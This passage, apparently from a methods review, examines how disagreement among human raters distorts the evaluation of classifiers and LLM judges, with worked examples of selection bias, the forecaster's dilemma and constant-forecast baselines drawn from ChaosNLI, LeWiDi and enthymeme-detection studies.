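| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, the judge seems to agree with people as well as they agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this is an illusion created by the contested pairs, and they show this with a simulated judge that answers at random. If two people answer a yes/no question differently, they have zero agreement, but any third answer must match one of them. On these items, the random judge therefore agrees with people half of the time and scores higher than they do.

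The comparison within each row is less informative than it looks because the same votes define the groups and measure human agreement. The 1.00 for unanimous pairs and the very low figure in the last row follow largely from how the researchers formed the groups. The two columns also measure different things, since one compares individuals and the other compares majorities.

Unanimous pairs give better evidence of the judge's errors. It disagreed with the raters on 11% of them in MNLI and 20% in SNLI. Five matching votes are a good sign, though not proof, that everyone would agree. When Nie and colleagues collected 50 new votes on each of 100 unanimous SNLI pairs, the average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Most of the judge's disagreements with unanimous raters are therefore probably real errors, although Elangovan and colleagues had not optimised the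 prompts, and better prompts might have led to fewer.

On contested items, even the ranking of judges can depend on which human answer is the reference. Elangovan and colleagues compared judges' ratings of summary relevance with the median of three expert ratings. On the summaries with the least agreement, Mistral Large 2 had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the median and Claude 3 Sonnet had 0.36. When a single expert's rating replaced the median, the correlations fell to 0.19 for Mistral and 0.22 for Claude, which reversed their order.

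### Different causes of the same split

Low-agreement items can include both items on which people hold firm, opposing views and items on which they can't decide. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove the disagreement caused by indecision from the score. It estimates how consistently raters repeat their own answers, uses this to separate each rater's stable opinion from noise, and compares each prediction with those individual opinions instead of the majority label.

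Scoring a classifier of toxic comments against raters' firm individual opinions, instead of the majority's, lowered its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73 (guessing scores 0.5). Even a better classifier might not reach 0.95 on this measure. If 30% of people firmly disagree with the majority about a comment, any single answer contradicts at least 30% of people. The method also requires knowing how consistent raters are, which can't be determined from most datasets.

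Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, look at raters who consider more than one answer reasonable. Most datasets use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose that 20% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% accept both. If a share *f* of the last group chooses "toxic" when forced to pick, the observed share is

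0.20 + 0.30*f*,

which can be anything from 20 to 50%. The soft label therefore depends on how undecided people break ties, as well as on what they think of the comment.

If a judge breaks ties differently from people, a comparison of forced choices counts the difference as an error. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They measured performance on practical tasks, such as deciding which replies to suppress and estimating how many are toxic.

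Their general model multiplies the shares of raters with each response set (the answers a rater considers acceptable) by two tables of probabilities, one for mistakes and one for how raters pick an answer from their set. It assumes both tables are the same for all raters, which is doubtful if strict raters choose "toxic" when unsure. Asking raters for their response sets, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, avoids having to infer the sets from forced choices. It would also distinguish an item on which half the raters accept only "yes" and half only "no" from one on which every rater accepts both. Forced choices could split 50/50 on either item, but a judge's answer would contradict some raters' considered views only on the first.

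### Defining the low-agreement group

The two usual measures of agreement are the majority's share of the votes and the entropy of the votes. With two categories, both put items in the same order, but with three they can differ. A 50/50/0 split is more contested than a 60/20/20 split by majority share, but less contested by entropy (0.69 nats against 0.95). Majority share is better for judging whether the hard label is reliable, and entropy is better when a model has to predict how widely answers spread. Neither measures how far apart ratings are on an ordered scale, so variance is more suitable for that.

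A researcher then has to divide the items by level of agreement. LeWiDi's fixed thresholds are the same for every dataset, but the possible vote shares depend on the number of raters. Five raters can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which fall clearly into the high, mid and low groups. With six raters, splits of 5–1 and 4–2 give majority shares of 83.3% and 66.7%, almost exactly on LeWiDi's boundaries. Three raters can only be unanimous or split 2–1, and a 2–1 split is also on a boundary. Group sizes vary too, since the share of items with unanimous ratings ranged from 42% to 86% across LeWiDi's four datasets.

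Equal-sized bins, as in ChaosNLI, put the same number of items in each group. But the most contested fifth of one dataset may be less divided than the clearest fifth of another, so results for the lowest-agreement bin are not comparable across datasets. Equal-sized bins also need many votes per item, because five yes/no votes produce only three levels of agreement, and any finer division would be arbitrary.

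### Why a perfect model can look wrong

All of these definitions share a problem when votes are few. Suppose that 20% of people would call each of many chatbot replies unsafe, and five people vote on each. About 26% of the replies will split 3–2. Of these, four in five will have two "unsafe" votes and one in five will have three, so the average share of "unsafe" votes in the group is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%.

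A correct prediction of 20% for every reply will seem 24 percentage points too low. The table gives the expected squared error of three constant forecasts, counting only the "unsafe" category.

| Forecast for every reply | 5–0 splits (33% of replies) | 4–1 splits (42%) | 3–2 splits (26%) | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the true share | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.072 |
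| 50% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.122 |

The true forecast scores best over all replies. But a forecast of 0% scores better on the unanimous replies, and one of 50% scores better on the most divided ones, even though every reply has the same true share. Squared error is a proper score, so the problem comes from how the researcher selected the items.

Forecasters of rare events know this as the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public usually judges forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards those who always predict one. In their simulation, one forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome and another, the "extremist", always predicted values that were much too high. Over all cases, the first had a better log score (1.22 against 5.90, where lower is better). When only the highest 5% of outcomes were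 scored, the extremist did better (1.88 against 2.30).

The reason is that selecting cases by outcome changes which forecast gets the best score. If *g*(*y*) is the true probability of outcome *y* and the score has a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome, the log score rewards a forecast proportional to

*w*(*y*) *g*(*y*)

instead of *g*(*y*). In the example, *y* is the number of "unsafe" votes, and scoring only the 3–2 splits gives a weight of 1 to two or three votes and 0 to any other number. The true probabilities of two and three votes are 20.5% and 5.1%. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 80% and 20%, which correspond to the misleading average of 44%.

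Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. Having more raters has a similar effect here, because 100 people would almost never split 60/40 on a reply that only 20% of the population would call unsafe. The dilemma should therefore have little effect on the bins of Nie and colleagues, or on Kohli's finding, also based on 100 votes, that heavy label smoothing predicts the most contested pairs well but makes predictions for clear pairs worse. It is more likely to affect the results from LeWiDi, Elangovan and colleagues, and Pavlovic and colleagues, which use only a handful of votes per item.

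ChaosNLI shows how large the effect can be with real votes. Nie and colleagues chose its SNLI and MNLI pairs because the original raters had disagreed about them, but some turned out to be clear. In one, a character sees someone's hands "cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that this person was preparing to fire. The original raters split 3–2 in favour of neutral, but 94 of the 100 new raters chose entailment.

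The same problem affects a measure that Elangovan and colleagues propose for subjective ratings. They group items by the median or most common human rating, pool all the human votes in each group, and compare them with the judge's pooled ratings. Suppose again that every reply has a true "unsafe" share of 20%, but that three people rate each one. In the group with an "unsafe" majority, 69% of the human votes would be "unsafe". A judge that answered "unsafe" 20% of the time, as people do, would look far too lenient.

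### Remedies for the selection effect

A researcher can avoid this by sorting the items with some raters' votes and scoring the model against the other raters' votes. If the raters are independent, the sorting votes don't affect the errors in the scoring votes. In the example, the scoring votes average 20% "unsafe" whether the sorting votes were split or unanimous, so the true forecast has the best expected squared error in every group of items. In ChaosNLI, the five original votes were used to select the pairs, and the 100 new ones are used for scoring.

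Using separate raters to sort and to score makes the division into high- and low-agreement groups coarser. With five raters, three might be used to sort the replies and two to score the predictions. Three raters would split on 48% of the replies with a true share of 20%, compared with 75% of those with a true share of 50%, so many fairly clear replies would end up in the low-agreement group. Averaging the results over all ten ways of choosing the three would reduce the noise, but the low-agreement group would still include many fairly clear replies.

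Splitting the raters is fair to a model that knows every item's true share, but a well-calibrated model with less information can still look biased. For example, the model that predicts 30% for every reply is calibrated overall when half the replies have a true share of 10% and half have 50%. If three raters sort the replies, the true share averages 39% among those they disagreed on and 20% among the others, so the model's forecasts will seem too low in the first group and too high in the second. The model does fail to identify contested items, but it would be a mistake to treat this as poor calibration and raise all its forecasts.

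To check calibration, the researcher should group items by something known before the votes, such as topic, source or text length. One LeWiDi dataset, for example, contains tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, and scoring each topic separately would not select items by outcome. It is also safe to group items by the forecast itself, as Lerch and colleagues explain, because a forecast of 30% should be right on average among all items that receive it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group.

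A researcher comparing two models needs the same groups of items for both, and could form them using a third model's predictions. Sorting items in advance can miss some that divide people for reasons no available feature reveals. Splitting the raters finds more of those items, so the two methods are useful together.

Reporting scores for every group, not just the contested one, is a weaker remedy. It shows when a model gains on contested items by doing worse on clear ones, as heavy label smoothing did, and it lets readers calculate the overall score by weighting each group by its size. But it doesn't remove the bias from any single group, since the true forecast in the table loses in two of the three groups.

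Another option is to keep every item and change the score. Lerch and colleagues tested versions of proper scores that put more weight on part of the range of outcomes, and under these the true forecaster again scored better than the extremist. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar remedy for single-number forecasts, again comparing forecasters over the same set of events.

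For a yes/no rating, the weight can go on decision thresholds. If thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 have a weight of 1 and all others have none, the expected penalty for predicting 50% when the true share is 20% is

∫ (*t* − 0.2) d*t* from 0.3 to 0.5 = 0.04.

If a score uses only thresholds near the middle, forecasts of 0% and 20% receive the same score, because they lead to the same decision at each of those thresholds. This suits a company whose own thresholds are near the middle, but it would not detect a model that ignores minorities of 20%. Giving the middle extra weight also doesn't necessarily make differences between models easier to detect. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, tests based on the ordinary log score did at least as well as tests based on weighted scores.

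### The constant forecast

Pastor and Oostdijk's *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes another weakness, which affects even a fair selection of contested items. A model that predicts about 50% for everything does well on contested items because the vote shares there are also close to 50%, so it "looks accurate on these items without knowing anything about them".

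If the same five votes select and score the items, even a perfect model cannot beat this constant forecast. On 3–2 splits, a forecast equal to the true share *q* has an expected squared error of

0.01 + 0.15(1 − 2*q*)²,

while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.01. Using separate raters to score the items makes the comparison fair, but the constant remains hard to beat. If the true share is 40%, always predicting 50% adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

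Nie and colleagues also tested a constant forecast that gave every label equal probability on every pair. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, it had a KL divergence of 0.356, compared with 0.665 for the best of the nine models, and a slightly better Jensen-Shannon distance than all nine. On the SNLI part, every model beat it on both measures. On both parts, DistilBERT was the least accurate of the nine models but had the lowest KL divergence among them, which suggests that making less confident predictions improved the score more than identifying the right label did. Much better predictions were possible on the MNLI part, where the votes of a second group of 100 people had a KL divergence of only 0.038.

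Researchers should therefore report a constant forecast's score next to the model's in each group. They should also report whether the model can distinguish contested items from the rest, for instance by correlating the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the human judgements, since a constant forecast cannot rank items.

Pastor and Oostdijk scored low-agreement items separately for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. For example, one tweet's writer doesn't want a Covid vaccine "because some days I would like to have babies", but doesn't state the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme. A classifier trained on the vote shares never gave a probability above 0.62, and it gave about the same probabilities to tweets that divided the raters as to tweets in which all five saw an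 enthymeme.

They compared this classifier with "betabin", which predicts a whole distribution for the number of votes. The two had almost the same F1 but differed on the other measures.

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares | Betabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Distance from vote shares (lower is better) | 0.339 | 0.323 | 0.282 |
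| Rank correlation between uncertainty and vote entropy (higher is better) | 0.058 | 0.172 | 0.282 |
| Calibration error against votes (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.017 |
| Gap between unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" tweets (higher is better) | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.286 |

The last row is the gap between the average probabilities a model gives to the two kinds of unanimous tweet, which would be zero for any constant forecast. The model trained on majority labels had the largest gap but the lowest rank correlation, so it could tell the two kinds of unanimous tweet apart but could not identify the contested ones. Pastor and Oostdijk also use calibration error to detect constant forecasts, which works for a constant 50% but not for a constant equal to the average vote share.

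Betabin's advantage in finding contested tweets is less certain than the table suggests, because the rank correlations there come from only 148 test tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,334, betabin's rank correlation was 0.209, compared with 0.172 for the model trained on vote shares. Both figures are low partly because five votes are a poor guide to how contested a tweet is, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.
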